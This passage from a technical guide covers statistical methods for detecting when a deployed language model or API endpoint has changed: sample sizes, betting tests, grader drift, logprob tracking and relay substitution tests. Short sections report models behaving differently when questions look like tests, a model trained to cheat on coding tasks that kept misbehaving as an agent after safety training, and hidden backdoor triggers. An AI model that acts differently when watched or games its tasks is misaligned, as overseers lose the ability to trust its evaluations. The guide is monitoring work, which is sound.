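where p₁ = 0.90 and p₂ = 0.87. The value z₁ = 1.96 comes from the 5% false alarm rate and z₂ = 0.84 from the 80% power. The square brackets hold the noise, because an answer that is right with probability p has a variance of p(1 − p). Here that gives 0.09 + 0.1131 = 0.2031, and

n = 2.80² × 0.2031 / 0.03² ≈ 1,770.

Halving the change to be detected roughly quadruples the number. Raising the power to 90% takes about 2,370 items.

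A test with 100 items in each period would detect a fall from 90% to 87% only about one time in ten. The standard error of the difference (its typical chance error) is √(0.2031/100), or 4.5 points, which is larger than the 3-point fall. The test would have 80% power only if the score fell to about 75%.

A result of "no change" from such a test is also weak evidence that behaviour is stable. If both periods score exactly 90% on 100 items, a 90% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −7 to +7 points. Kaplan reports such an interval with every negative result so that readers can judge how large a change might have gone undetected.

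Asking the same items in both periods saves a good deal, because hard items tend to stay hard and easy ones easy. Only the items whose result changes then carry information. Let b be the share of items that go from right to wrong, and c the share that go from wrong to right. The formula becomes

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [b + c − (b − c)²] / (b − c)²

If 5% of items get worse and 2% get better, the score falls by the same 3 points, but about 600 items are enough. The size of this reduction depends on how consistent the answers are between periods. If each result in the second period were unrelated to the first, 11.7% of items would get worse and 8.7% would get better, and the test would again need 1,770 items. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives formulas for such paired comparisons, and *evalci* (2026) describes software that calculates the required number of items, including for correlated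 results.

Asking each item several times reduces the noise from the model's randomness, but not the variation between items. In the example with 600 items, the variance per item is about 0.069. Suppose 0.050 of this comes from random variation in the answers and 0.019 from real differences in how items respond to the change. With five answers per item in each period, the random part falls to 0.010, so about 250 items are enough, but they require 1,250 requests per period instead of 600. Repeating items is therefore worthwhile when good items are scarce, but adding new ones is better if requests are expensive.

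Paraphrases are not independent items either. Kaplan wrote each question in six versions and found that the correlation between versions multiplied the variance of a comparison by up to three. The calculation must treat each question and its paraphrases as one unit, called a cluster. Counting 30 questions in six versions as 180 independent items overstates the test's precision.

Days and servers can matter in the same way. If the score on any single day is off by about one point for reasons unrelated to the items, asking all 1,770 items on one day in each period raises the smallest fall detectable with 80% power from 3 points to about 5. Adding items cannot remove this extra error, but spreading each period's items over five days lowers the smallest detectable fall to about 3.5 points.

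### Setting a threshold and a schedule

The alarm threshold has to account for both noise and importance, because a small test can show a five-point fall by chance, while a large test can detect a half-point fall that is too small to matter. The company might open an investigation when the confidence interval for the change excludes zero and the estimated fall is at least two points.

Some behaviours need a stricter rule. If the assistant reveals the invented employee's salary even once, someone should investigate immediately, whatever the average. A clean record gives limited assurance, because even after 300 independent attempts with no disclosure, the true rate could still be as high as 1%, by the usual 95% bound of 3/n.

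The test schedule depends on cost and on how long the company can tolerate an undetected fault. The company might run a small set of items every day, and the full set every month and after any announced change to the model, prompt or index. Each additional test also increases the chance of a false alarm.

### Why repeated looks raise false alarms

A 5% false alarm rate applies to a single test planned in advance. If the company runs an independent test at this level every week, the probability of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95⁵², or 93%. Weekly tests that share a baseline are not fully independent, which lowers the figure somewhat. Testing a growing sample repeatedly also raises the false alarm rate. Someone who tests after each tenth of the planned data is collected, and stops as soon as a result is significant, has a false alarm rate of about 19%.

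Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, simulated what he calls the industry default, which tests a moving window of recent data at the 5% significance level after every new observation. This procedure gave false alarms in 75% of the simulated series without drift on one dataset and 67% on another.

One remedy is to divide the 5% significance level among all the planned tests. With 52 weekly tests, each gets about 0.1%, and the number of independent items needed to detect the fall from 90% to 87% rises from 1,770 to about 3,900. Testing several behaviours at once creates the same problem. *evalci* offers standard corrections for this and applies them to every comparison, including those the user did not plan to report.

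Another remedy is an anytime-valid test, whose false alarm rate stays within its limit however often the tester checks the results and whenever she stops. Many such tests work like a series of bets. The tester starts with an imaginary fortune of 1, bets that the system has become worse, and reports a change if the fortune reaches 20. If the system has not changed, the bets are fair, so the fortune does not grow on average. By Ville's inequality, the probability that it ever reaches 20 is then at most 1/20, or 5%.

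To test the assistant, she could bet on each item whose result differs between the old and current versions. If the assistant hasn't changed, such an item is equally likely to have become worse or better. She stakes 40% of her fortune on "worse", which multiplies her fortune by 1.4 when she is right and by 0.6 when she is wrong. These two factors average 1. If, as before, 5% of items get worse and 2% get better, her fortune typically reaches 20 after about 32 items with a changed result, or about 450 items altogether. This bet detects only deterioration. To detect improvements too, she would need a second bet and would have to split the 5% between the two bets.

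The guarantee has conditions that are easy to break, and one is that the tester must not reuse baseline answers. Suppose the original run scored 91% by luck, when the true rate was 90%. If she compares each week's new answers with the same stored answers and keeps multiplying her fortune, the lucky point counts as new evidence every week and will eventually trigger an alarm, even if the model has not changed. She must either put fresh questions to the old version, while the provider still offers it, or store a large supply of baseline answers and use each one once.

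A long quiet period also slows detection. With a fixed stake of 40%, the fortune typically shrinks to about 0.013 after 50 changed items that divide evenly between better and worse. If the system then deteriorates, the fortune takes about 78 more changed items to reach 20, compared with 32 if there had been no quiet period. The tester can restart the betting at intervals, which requires dividing the 5% among the restarts, or use a method that adjusts the stakes. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) describes monitoring in general as a trade-off between false alarms and delay.

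### The auditing test of Richter and colleagues

Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, turned the betting idea into a test for language models, which they presented at the ICLR conference in 2025. It needs no access to the model's internals and proceeds as follows:

1. The tester sends a batch of prompts to both the baseline version and the current version.
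2. A scoring function gives every answer a number between 0 and 1. For toxicity, Richter and colleagues used Perspective API, a classifier whose score estimates the share of readers who would find a text toxic.
3. A small neural network, φ, converts each score into a betting value. Its training on earlier batches taught it to give higher values to baseline scores than to current ones.
4. For each prompt, with baseline score s and current score s′, the tester multiplies her fortune by (1 + φ(s) − φ(s′)) / e^ε.
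5. If the fortune reaches 20, she reports a change. If not, she trains the network on the new batch as well and continues.

The network's values always lie between −½ and ½, so the fortune cannot become negative. The network sets each bet before it trains on the answers that decide that bet, so when the two versions behave alike, φ(s) and φ(s′) have the same average and the bet is fair. Because the network uses the whole distribution of scores, it can also detect changes that leave the average score the same, such as an increase in extremely toxic answers balanced by a decrease in mildly rude ones.

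The tolerance ε is the amount of change the tester accepts. Richter and colleagues measure the distance between two versions as the largest difference in average value that any permitted network can produce. The test divides the fortune by e^ε at every step. Since 1 + ε is never larger than e^ε, the fortune does not grow on average as long as the true distance is at most ε.

The main experiment used three open models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, each trained on unsafe answers and saved at ten stages of training. With ε = 0 and up to 2,000 prompts, the test detected a change in even the stages closest to the original in almost 80% of 48 runs. The more a model had changed, the fewer prompts the test needed. The false alarm rate stayed below 5% in comparisons of each unmodified model with itself.

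The researchers also trained Llama 3 8B on five groups of ordinary tasks. All five versions became more toxic. The most toxic, which had learned to describe code, detect stereotypes and alter sentences, was more toxic than a version deliberately trained to refuse less. To choose a strict tolerance, the researchers measured how far the original model's behaviour shifted when they changed only its sampling settings, which gave ε = 0.0038. The test still detected all five versions in every run. It detected a version less often as the tolerance approached that version's true distance from the original.

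Two translation experiments show how much the result depends on the choice of tolerance. Both set the tolerance, ε, to the amount by which Llama 3's scores changed when example translations were added to the prompt. For the smaller Llama 3, ε was 0.0072, and the test distinguished the model from Aya-23-8B, a general multilingual model, in nearly all runs after 100 prompts. For the larger Llama 3, the examples had a much greater effect, so ε was 0.0604. The test then found no significant difference from the larger Aya-23-35B in ten runs of up to 600 prompts, so a company using this tolerance would have accepted the difference between Llama 3's average translation score of 0.079 and Aya's 0.123.

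Some of the evidence against repeating a standard test is thin. Richter and colleagues compared their own test with repeated use of the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which gave false alarms in 8.3% of runs for two of the three models, against at most 4.2% for theirs. With 24 runs per model, that is two false alarms against one or none. The argument against repeating a standard test depends more on probability theory and on Li's larger effect than on this comparison.

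The distance is hard to estimate. For two of the altered models, the estimate kept rising until the researchers had used the whole dataset, so a tolerance measured with few prompts may not be comparable with one measured with many. The test is also unsuited to rare, isolated changes, such as a hidden phrase that triggers bad behaviour, because ordinary prompts may never contain the phrase. With ε above zero, the test cannot apply separate tolerances to several behaviours at once. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (2026) later extended betting to unstructured data such as live traffic.

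### When the measurement is at fault

All these tests depend on the score meaning the same thing each time. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) uses its title phrase for cases in which a system is failing while every measurement in use stays normal. Bajaj classed 19 of 36 publicly documented incidents (53%) as silent, meaning that people discovered them through an audit, a manual review or a complaint instead of an alarm. In five incidents the evaluation itself was at fault. All five were silent, which follows from how Bajaj defines that category.

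Like the cases described earlier, these incidents can't be used to estimate a failure rate for deployed systems, because they come largely from court documents, regulators and the press. Bajaj was also the only person to judge how each one came to light. A second engineer agreed with Bajaj on the category of failure for all 20 incidents in a sample, but did not check whether the failures were silent. Bajaj's distinction between kinds of blindness is more useful than the percentage. Some failures leave no trace in any available signal, but most of the deployment failures Bajaj examined would have shown up in a known check that nobody had installed.

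Tests that measure a convenient substitute for accuracy can miss a fall in accuracy itself. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) examined whether falling coherence or stability would give early warning of falling accuracy in long dialogues. As the model became less accurate, its replies grew more alike and remained coherent, so an alarm set for a drop in either measure would not have gone off. Some test items therefore need answers that a person or program can check directly.

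#### Graders that change

A model grader can drift like any other hosted model. When Li switched from one version of Google's Gemini to another to grade the same answers, most average scores rose by 0.02 to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. A rise of 0.07 is more than twice the three-point fall in the earlier example and could hide it. A stricter grading prompt lowered most scores by 0.04 to 0.23, which would make an unchanged system look as if it had seriously declined.

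Keeping the grader on one version prevents some of these changes. Running an openly released model on the company's own server gives more control, since nobody else can replace its weights. If the grader has to change, storing the answers allows the new grader to mark the baseline and current ones together. Kaplan points out that a grader's biases cancel in such a comparison if they affect both sets equally. The biases do not cancel if the grader cannot detect the kind of change that occurred in the model's behaviour.

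Li's remedy is a set of anchor items, which are fixed answers that people have already marked. The current grader marks them again at intervals. Since the answers and the human marks stay the same, a change in the gap between the human marks and the grader's suggests that the grader has changed. Li runs one betting test on the anchors and another on the system's scores. If both raise an alarm, Li's rule is to attribute the alarms to the grader, unless the anchors' alarm comes too long after the system's.

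In simulations with 200 anchors, the grader marked one anchor for every five ordinary items. On a dataset of assistant answers, this setup detected the new Gemini version in all 60 runs, typically after about 500 items, or 100 anchor markings. With 50 anchors and one marking per 20 items, it detected the change in only 4 runs. When Li used the stricter prompt and allowed the anchors a delay of up to 300 items, the rule correctly attributed the change to the grader in 110 of 120 runs. In half of these runs the system had also become worse, but the rule does not report that separately. After such an alarm, the company has to repair the grader before it can trust any conclusion about the system.

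Li's grader scores came from a stored table, so an unchanged grader always gave an anchor the same mark. A live grader may give the same anchor different marks even when the grader has not changed, so the baseline should average several markings of each anchor. Otherwise, a chance error in the first marking could later look like drift.

#### Items that leak or go out of date

If test items enter a model's training data, the next version may answer them better without improving on anything else, which can hide a real decline. Published benchmarks are most at risk. Private items are safer, although a hosted model's provider receives every item the company sends. The company can keep a reserve set that it rarely uses. If scores rise on the regular items but stay flat on the reserve set, leakage is a likely explanation.

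Items also go out of date. If the company raises parental leave from ten days to twelve, a system that correctly answers "twelve" starts to lose points. Each item should therefore name the document that supports its answer, so that an edit to the document prompts a review of the item. After correcting an item, the tester has to mark each answer, old or new, by the rule that applied when the system gave it, or leave the item out of the comparison. Li also recommends having people mark the anchors again from time to time, because standards for a good answer can change.

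#### Models that recognise tests

A model may behave differently when a question looks like a test. Kaplan's two model graders rated how test-like the questions were, giving an average of 6 out of 7. Among the 30 self-interest questions, answers to the more test-like ones drifted no less than answers to the others. This is mildly reassuring, but all the questions came from a test and both models were small, so Kaplan could not rule out an effect.

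Kaplan also describes 2025 work by MacDiarmid and colleagues on a model that had learned to cheat in coding tasks. Safety training with chat-style prompts made it behave well in chat tests, but it still misbehaved when acting as an agent. A company whose assistant uses tools should therefore test it on tasks with tools as well as on questions.

Test requests are harder for the model to recognise if they resemble ordinary work. The tester can send them through ordinary accounts at varied times, with the usual system prompt and without phrases such as "this is an evaluation". She can also compare the results with statistics on real users' requests. If refusals stay at 2% on the test items but rise to 8% on similar requests from staff, either the model treats the test items differently or they no longer represent what staff ask.

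## Checking whether an API still serves the same model

When a company's test scores fall, the cause may be a change by the provider or something in the company's own prompts and documents. The company can narrow this down by checking the model's endpoint separately. This check compares the endpoint's current output with a reference, without grading answers as right or wrong. The cheapest versions cost so little that a company can run them every hour.

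### Why the provider's labels do not settle the question

*Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of change that can occur under the same model name. In version drift, the provider keeps the model but delivers it differently, for example with new safety filters or default settings. In product drift, the provider replaces the model, removes it or redirects requests to another one.

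Public documentation is of limited help in checking whether an API still serves the same model. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) examined what nine companies that sell access to their own models disclose about changes. All nine offer dated or versioned names, but only two publish a central list of the versions that their moving names (those that can be switched to a different version) currently point to. None gives outsiders a way to confirm that the model answering their requests is the one described in the safety evaluation. The study measured disclosure, so it does not show how often the companies change anything.

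The system_fingerprint code that comes with some OpenAI responses varies routinely, so a new code is not a reliable sign that the model has changed. For *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, Ristea and Mavroudis (2026) collected 69,600 of these codes between March and May 2026 by sending one fixed prompt, with fixed settings and from one account, to six OpenAI model names. Even the steadiest name, a dated version of GPT-4o from May 2024, returned 37 different codes, and a dated version of GPT-4.1 returned 163. No code accounted for more than 18.8% of the responses under any name. OpenAI has also marked the field as deprecated, and its newer Responses API does not include it.

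### Comparing two distributions

A tester compares the endpoint with a reference, which can be the same endpoint at an earlier date, a copy of an openly released model on her own server, or the original provider if she buys access through a reseller. Let P(y | x) be the probability that the reference gives response y to prompt x, and Q(y | x) the probability that the endpoint gives it today. The tester wants to know whether P = Q for all the prompts she cares about. A single new answer proves little, so she has to compare samples from both.

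Some methods need only the response text, which every API returns, while others also need log probabilities. Chauvin and colleagues sent requests to the endpoints listed on OpenRouter, a gateway to more than 60 providers, and found that 164 of the 710 endpoints that responded (23%) returned log probabilities.

With logprobs, a tester can detect a change using far fewer requests. Suppose the assistant's answer about parental leave begins with "ten" 73% of the time, and a change at the provider lowers this to 70%. To detect the difference from the text alone, with 80% power and a 5% false alarm rate, the tester would need about 3,500 answers from each period. With logprobs, each response gives her the probability directly, with only small fluctuations from rounding.

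### Model equality testing

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a test that needs only text. The tester collects an average of ten responses per prompt from each side, for about 25 prompts. She then measures how similar two responses to the same prompt are by counting the positions at which they agree. The distance between the two distributions, called the maximum mean discrepancy or MMD, is

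MMD = A(P,P) + A(Q,Q) − 2 × A(P,Q)

where A(P,P) is the average similarity between two reference responses, A(Q,Q) between two current responses, and A(P,Q) between one of each. If nothing has changed, responses agree as often across the two groups as within them, and the distance is close to zero.

For example, on a prompt with a one-word answer, the reference model might answer "ten" 73% of the time and "twelve" 27%, while the current endpoint answers "ten" 88% of the time and "twelve" 12%. Two reference answers match with probability 0.73² + 0.27² = 0.606, two current answers match with probability 0.789, and a reference answer matches a current one with probability 0.675. The distance between the two distributions is 0.606 + 0.789 − 2 × 0.675 = 0.045.

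A permutation test shows whether chance could explain such a distance. The tester pools all the responses, splits them at random into two groups of the original sizes and recalculates the distance. She repeats this perhaps 1,000 times. The p-value is the share of random splits with a distance at least as large as the distance between the real groups. She reports a change if the p-value is below her chosen false alarm rate.

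Gao and colleagues tried the test on open models that they had altered by storing the weights in fewer bits or by adding a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern in the text. With 25 prompts made from Wikipedia passages, the median power was 77.4%. Power was much lower when the only alteration was a move from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers. The test also detected further training on computer code more than half the time after only 42 steps, although the prompts were unrelated to code. A fixed set of prompts can therefore reveal a change made for an unrelated purpose, which matters for all the methods below.

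In summer 2024 they applied the test to 31 commercial endpoints from nine companies, all serving Meta's openly released Llama models. An endpoint passed if its output matched that of Meta's weights at either 32 or 16 bits, and 11 of the 31 failed. Perplexity's endpoints failed every test. The output of its Llama 3 8B differed from that of Meta's weights about as much as the output of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo did. Each test cost at most $0.93. Percy Liang, who co-wrote the paper, also co-founded Together AI, one of the nine companies. All of Together's endpoints passed. The paper discloses his connection and says Together did not see the results before publication.

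A distance from published weights is evidence that the host altered the model or set it up differently, but the tester has to repeat the comparison to find out when the change happened. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) introduces Stability Monitor, a system that sends 800 short requests every few hours, converts the responses into embeddings and compares them with a stored baseline. It accumulates evidence with a method related to the betting tests for repeated checks. On the researchers' own server, it detected a new model, a new version, different serving software and lower numerical precision at the next check. It took 18 checks to detect a reduction in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6.

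In November 2025, Stability Monitor raised an alarm at nearly every check of Kimi K2 on the hosting service DeepInfra, but at none on the endpoint run by Moonshot, the model's developer. DeepInfra may have been changing something every few hours. It may also have been spreading requests across differently configured servers, so that each new baseline and the check after it sampled different mixtures of servers. An alarm for a third host, Parasail, was caused by a move to another hardware supplier after a machine failed, which the company confirmed. Leshin and colleagues do not publish a false alarm rate for Stability Monitor, and the system reuses each baseline until the next alarm, so an unusual baseline could affect many checks.

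### Logprob tracking

Chauvin and colleagues reduce the test to one very short request. The procedure is:

1. Send the prompt "x" several times in each period. Ask for one token of output and the logprobs of the most probable tokens, of which providers return between 5 and 20.
2. If a token is missing from one response's list but appears in others, enter the lowest logprob on that list, because the missing value cannot be higher.
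3. For each token, calculate its average logprob in each period.
4. Take the absolute difference between the two averages for every token, and average these differences over all n tokens:

S = (1/n) × Σ |ā_i(1) − ā_i(2)|

5. Run a permutation test on S.

In the leave allowance example, "ten" falls from 73% to 70%, so its logprob moves from −0.31 to −0.36. "Twelve" rises from 27% to 30%, and its logprob moves from −1.31 to −1.20. The statistic is S = (0.05 + 0.11)/2 = 0.08. Suppose single readings of a logprob vary by about 0.05 around their average. With ten readings in each period, the difference between the two averages has a chance error of about 0.02. The change for "twelve" is five times as large as that error, so twenty requests are enough to detect a change that would otherwise take 7,000.

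A single-letter prompt such as "x" is enough because fine-tuning (further training) or quantisation usually alters weights throughout the model, which shifts the output probabilities for almost any input. Replacing "x" with a 33-token prompt improved detection by only about one percentage point.

#### The TinyChange benchmark

To measure sensitivity, the researchers created TinyChange, a benchmark that makes 58 altered copies of a model. Some copies receive between 1 and 512 steps of fine-tuning on single examples. Others lose a fraction of their weights or have random noise added to the weights. The researchers used the benchmark on five open models with up to 8 billion parameters and scored each method by its AUC, the probability that comparing the original with an altered copy produces a larger distance than comparing the original with itself. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives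 1.

| Method | AUC | Cost of hourly sampling for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Logprob tracking | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Accuracy on 100 multiple-choice algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Model equality testing | 0.670 | $146 |

The costs assume GPT-4.1's prices and one request per prompt each hour. A full test with ten fresh requests every hour would cost ten times as much, which for logprob tracking is still only about $1.40 a year. Logprob tracking's advantage over the algebra questions is mainly its lower price, since the 95% confidence intervals for their AUCs overlap widely (0.864 to 0.958 for logprob tracking and 0.802 to 0.944 for the algebra questions). Model equality testing scored poorly because most of the changes in TinyChange are far smaller than those its inventors had tried. When the researchers deleted weights, model equality testing was reliable only once half of them were deleted,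 whereas logprob tracking reliably detected the loss of one in 1,024.

All the methods had trouble detecting fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains small additional matrices instead of the whole model. In one model, a single LoRA step changed the weights about 3,000 times less than a step of ordinary fine-tuning.

#### Watching 189 endpoints

The researchers then sent "x" every hour to 189 commercial endpoints from ten providers. They collected over 1.7 million responses in more than four months. They monitored many endpoints for only part of that period, so the total monitoring time was 42.8 endpoint-years.

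Every hour, the researchers compared the latest 24 responses with the 24 before them. They reported a change only if S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average for that endpoint. An S of 1.0 means that the probability of a typical listed token had changed by a factor of about 2.7, so the researchers deliberately ignored most changes as small as those in TinyChange.

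Even so, they found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or 0.86 per endpoint-year. Fireworks had the highest rate, at 2.2. OpenAI had none in 6.9 endpoint-years, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.4. Thirty-four of the suspected changes affected openly released models, whose weights anyone can download and keep. The host of such a model can still change how it behaves by altering the numerical precision or serving software, or by loading different weights, though users may assume that the model is fixed.

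No provider confirmed any of the changes. Lambda and Nebius replied that they could not share details, though Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. xAI and Fireworks did not reply. Two of the 37 changes appear to be duplicates, because the same change occurred on a free and a paid endpoint for the same model.

OpenAI's August 2024 version of GPT-4o returned 129 different system_fingerprint codes in two months of 2026, but logprob tracking showed no large change in the model between June and December 2025. Although the periods differ, most new codes probably reflect changes that have little effect on the output.

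### B3IT: prompts on which two tokens are tied

Most endpoints return no logprobs. For these, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) developed B3IT (black-box border input tracking) in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*. A border input is a prompt for which two or more tokens tie for the highest score as the first token of the response.

#### Why low temperature helps

If one of two tokens leads the other by d in logits, its probability at temperature T is

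p = 1 / (1 + e^(−d/T))

At an exact tie, d = 0 and each token has a probability of 50% at any temperature. If a small change to the model gives one token a lead of 0.01, its probability at T = 1 rises to 50.25%, and the tester would need more than 600,000 responses from each period to detect the difference reliably. At T = 0.001 its probability rises to 99.995%, and a handful of responses is enough because the other token almost never appears.

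Low temperature has the opposite effect on ordinary prompts. If a token leads by 1 and the change reduces its lead to 0.99, the server returns that token every time, both before and after the change. Chauvin and colleagues prove that, as the temperature approaches zero, the signal-to-noise ratio tends to zero when a single token leads, and to infinity for almost every possible small change when two or more are tied.

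With exact arithmetic, two tokens' scores would almost never tie. Real servers round their numbers, which can make two close scores equal, and small differences in calculation between requests then determine which token ranks first. B3IT therefore uses the non-determinism that interferes with other tests.

#### Finding border inputs

The tester sends many one-token prompts three times each at temperature 0 and keeps those that produce more than one first token. If two tokens are equally likely, three requests will produce both 75% of the time. The researchers calculated that sending each prompt up to three times takes the fewest requests per border input found, unless more than three-quarters of all prompts are border inputs.

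The search for border inputs covered 131 endpoints, 78 models and 34 providers. With up to 2,000 prompts per endpoint, it found at least one border input on 76% of the endpoints, or 78% when it included models that had to reason before answering. Border inputs for one model rarely work for another, so the tester has to search again after a confirmed change of model.

The method does not work on some endpoints because their responses vary too little. An earlier search found 50 border inputs for Claude Sonnet 4.5 through Anthropic's interface and none through Amazon Bedrock. Suzuki similarly found that Claude Haiku 4.5 varied far less through Amazon. If an endpoint's responses never vary, the tester does not need border inputs, because any difference from a stored response is a sign of change.

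#### Comparing three new samples with fifty old ones

After choosing five border inputs, the tester sends each one 50 times and records each first token's share of the responses as the reference. At every later check, she sends each input three times and calculates the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the reference shares and the new ones. If the reference was evenly split between two tokens and all three new responses start with the same one of them, the distance is (|1 − 0.5| + |0 − 0.5|)/2 = 0.5. If the new responses split two to one, it is 0.17. She then averages the distances over the five inputs.

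On nine open models altered with TinyChange, B3IT reached an AUC of 0.9, with hourly checks costing $2.20 a year. The best text-only alternative, a version of model equality testing at temperature 0, reached 0.88 and cost $67 a year.

For the field study, the researchers started with 93 endpoints, found border inputs on 53 and checked those endpoints daily for 23 days. They counted a change when the average distance stayed below 0.5 for at least four days and then above 0.5 for at least four more. Eight endpoints met this condition. One change matched Together AI's public changelog. On 29 January 2026, the company redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to a different model with 14 billion parameters. Two other changes affected the same DeepSeek model on two other hosts. They may be related to a similar redirection that Together announced on 23 January, but the researchers could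 not confirm this.

Eight changes in 53 × 23 endpoint-days is about 2.4 per endpoint-year, nearly three times the rate in the logprob study. The two rates are hard to compare because, with only eight events, the true rate could be anywhere from about 1 to 5 per endpoint-year, and because the researchers chose mostly cheap endpoints, whose hosts may change them more often.

### How often B3IT would raise a false alarm

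Three responses is a small sample, and whether it is enough depends on the decision rule. If two tokens are equally likely, all three responses will match with probability 2 × 0.5³ = 25%, even if the model hasn't changed.

The pseudocode published with B3IT reports a change if the set of tokens differs from the reference on even one prompt. With three samples from each of five evenly tied prompts, the probability of a false alarm at each check would be 1 − 0.75⁵, or 76%, which is too high for the rule to be usable.

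Suppose instead that all five prompts must return three identical tokens. If the prompts are independent, this happens by chance in 0.25⁵ of checks, or about 0.1%. A company that checks every hour makes 8,760 checks a year and would get roughly nine false alarms. With one check a day, it would get about one every three years. Checking 50 endpoints daily would produce about 18 a year.

False alarms are more common when the two tokens are not equally likely. If one has a probability of 70% and the other 30%, three responses to the same prompt agree 37% of the time. All five prompts produce three matching responses in 0.7% of checks, which means about 60 false alarms a year with hourly checks. The tester should therefore choose inputs whose 50 reference responses are split almost evenly between the two tokens.

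Requiring the signal to persist is much more effective. If the checks are independent, two hourly alarms in a row would occur by chance less than once a century with evenly tied prompts. The checks may not be independent, because requests sent close together can reach the same servers under the same load and so tend to give similar results. The field study's four-day requirement guards against false alarms from such temporary conditions, but it delays every alarm by four days and misses any change that the provider reverses sooner.

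These calculations do not apply to an endpoint whose behaviour alternates between several server configurations. Before relying on any threshold, the company should run the check for a few weeks and count how often it would have raised an alarm. The company can compare the dates of those alarms with the provider's announcements and its own behavioural test results.

### Testing resold access

A relay is a service that resells access to many companies' models through one interface. It can save money by charging for an expensive model and answering with a cheap one. A customer who wants to know whether the relay serves the model it advertises would naturally compare its answers with the original provider's rather than with the relay's own past answers. *KBF* (2026) gives another reason for this choice: relays change their suppliers and settings so often that a stable history is difficult to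 collect.

*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, October 2026) presents a test based on models' habits when making arbitrary choices. For example, when asked to pick a random number, each model favours certain numbers. The test has five such questions, two in Chinese and three in English, each with a fixed set of possible answers, such as letters, numbers or colours. The tester asks the original provider each question 1,000 times and records how often it gives each answer, then asks the relay each question 50 times, for a total of 250 requests. Answers that break the required format count as a separate category.

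For each question, a chi-squared test compares the two sets of counts and gives a p-value. The five p-values are then combined with the formula

T = (1/5) × Σ tan[π × (½ − p_j)]

which is converted back into a single p-value, ½ − arctan(T)/π. This way of combining them gives great weight to strong evidence from one question. If four questions have p-values of 0.5 and one has 0.001, the combined p-value is about 0.005, and the tester rejects the relay's claim at the 5% level. A relay that recognised four of the questions and sent them to the real model could still fail on the fifth.

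The researchers tested 240 substitutions, using each of 16 current models in place of each of the others. Most substitutions had an average p-value between 0.0001 and 0.001. The hardest to detect, Tencent's Hy3 in place of GLM-5.3, averaged about 0.005. For the four models whose costs they analysed, one test of a relay cost between $0.003 and $0.048, and the reference cost at most $0.96. The same reference can be used for many tests, but only until the original provider changes the model.

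Failing the test does not prove fraud. Miao and colleagues also changed settings while keeping the same model. When they told DeepSeek Flash to answer in lowercase or in JSON, a common data format, the test rejected it in at least 99 of 100 audits. The test rejected Claude Sonnet 5.5 less often, in at most 31% of audits after minor changes such as a neutral system prompt. A relay that adds a harmless instruction could therefore look like one that has swapped the model.

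The researchers also estimated which model a relay had substituted and for what share of requests. With ten answers per question, they identified the right substitute in 99.9% of cases. The tests were simulations using stored answers from the same 16 models, so they do not show how the method would perform on a real relay that substitutes a model outside that set.

Passing a model equality test is weaker evidence than failing one. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied this kind of test to three "shadow APIs", unofficial services that claim to offer well-known models. It warns against treating a pass as proof that the model is genuine, since the test covers only the prompts in the sample. A shadow API could also answer recognisable test questions with the advertised model and everything else with a cheaper one.

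### Choosing a method

| Method | What it needs to see | Requests to the endpoint per check | Best suited to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model equality testing | Text | About 250, each with up to 50 tokens of output | Comparing a host with published weights |
| Stability Monitor | Text | 800, each with a few tokens | Regular checks where the budget allows |
| Logprob tracking | Logprobs | 10 in the benchmark, each with one token | Hourly checks of endpoints that return logprobs |
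| B3IT | First token of the text | 15, each with one token | Hourly or daily checks of other endpoints |
| Relay test of Miao and colleagues | Text | 250 short answers | Comparing a reseller with the original provider |

The shortest requests are the easiest for a provider to obstruct. In September 2025 OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from its GPT-4.1 models when customers reached them through OpenRouter, but not through its own interface. B3IT failed on two endpoints because the models reasoned before answering and the API hid that reasoning, so the first token was never visible.

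A company should also read its contract before automating any of these checks. According to Abraham and Bucknall, six of the nine providers have terms that restrict benchmarking or forbid competitive uses in a way that might discourage outside evaluation.

### What these checks leave open

**Whether the change does harm.** Any lasting difference in output counts as a change, including an improvement. Gao and colleagues compared the distance between pairs of endpoints with the difference in their accuracy on a programming test. Distance explained only about 39% of the variation in that difference (R² = 0.392). Some pairs were far apart even though both endpoints solved fewer than 10% of the problems, because they failed in different ways. After an alarm, the company still has to run its own test items to see whether the answers got worse.

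A new model, a hidden system prompt and a different type of GPU can all shift the same probabilities, so a shift alone doesn't identify its cause. The Together redirection was product drift and Parasail's move to other hardware was version drift, but only the companies' statements distinguished the two.

**Changes that affect few requests.** In mid-August 2025, Anthropic misrouted about 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests. A tester sending one logprob request an hour would have had only about an 18% chance of getting a misrouted one in a window of 24 requests. Even then, one odd reading among 24 would have moved the averages far too little to reach the field study's threshold. Similarly, if a provider changes the model for only one region or group of customers, a tester outside it will not detect the change.

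**Changes later in the response.** Logprob tracking and B3IT examine only the first token. If a provider makes the model stop sooner, answers become shorter while the first token stays the same.

A provider can evade testing by recognising the test requests and keeping its answers to them constant while it changes its other responses. Ristea and Mavroudis describe a remedy called attestation, in which protected hardware at the provider signs each response together with a record of the exact weights and settings, so any change to them would alter the record. Attestation requires the provider's cooperation, and AI services do not yet have the systems needed to manage the signing keys.

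All these checks send prompts directly to the model's endpoint, so they miss changes in the deployer's own harness, like those in Claude Code in 2026. If the endpoint check finds no change while the score on the full assistant falls, the harness and the documents are the first places to look.

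## Monitoring live traffic for slow change

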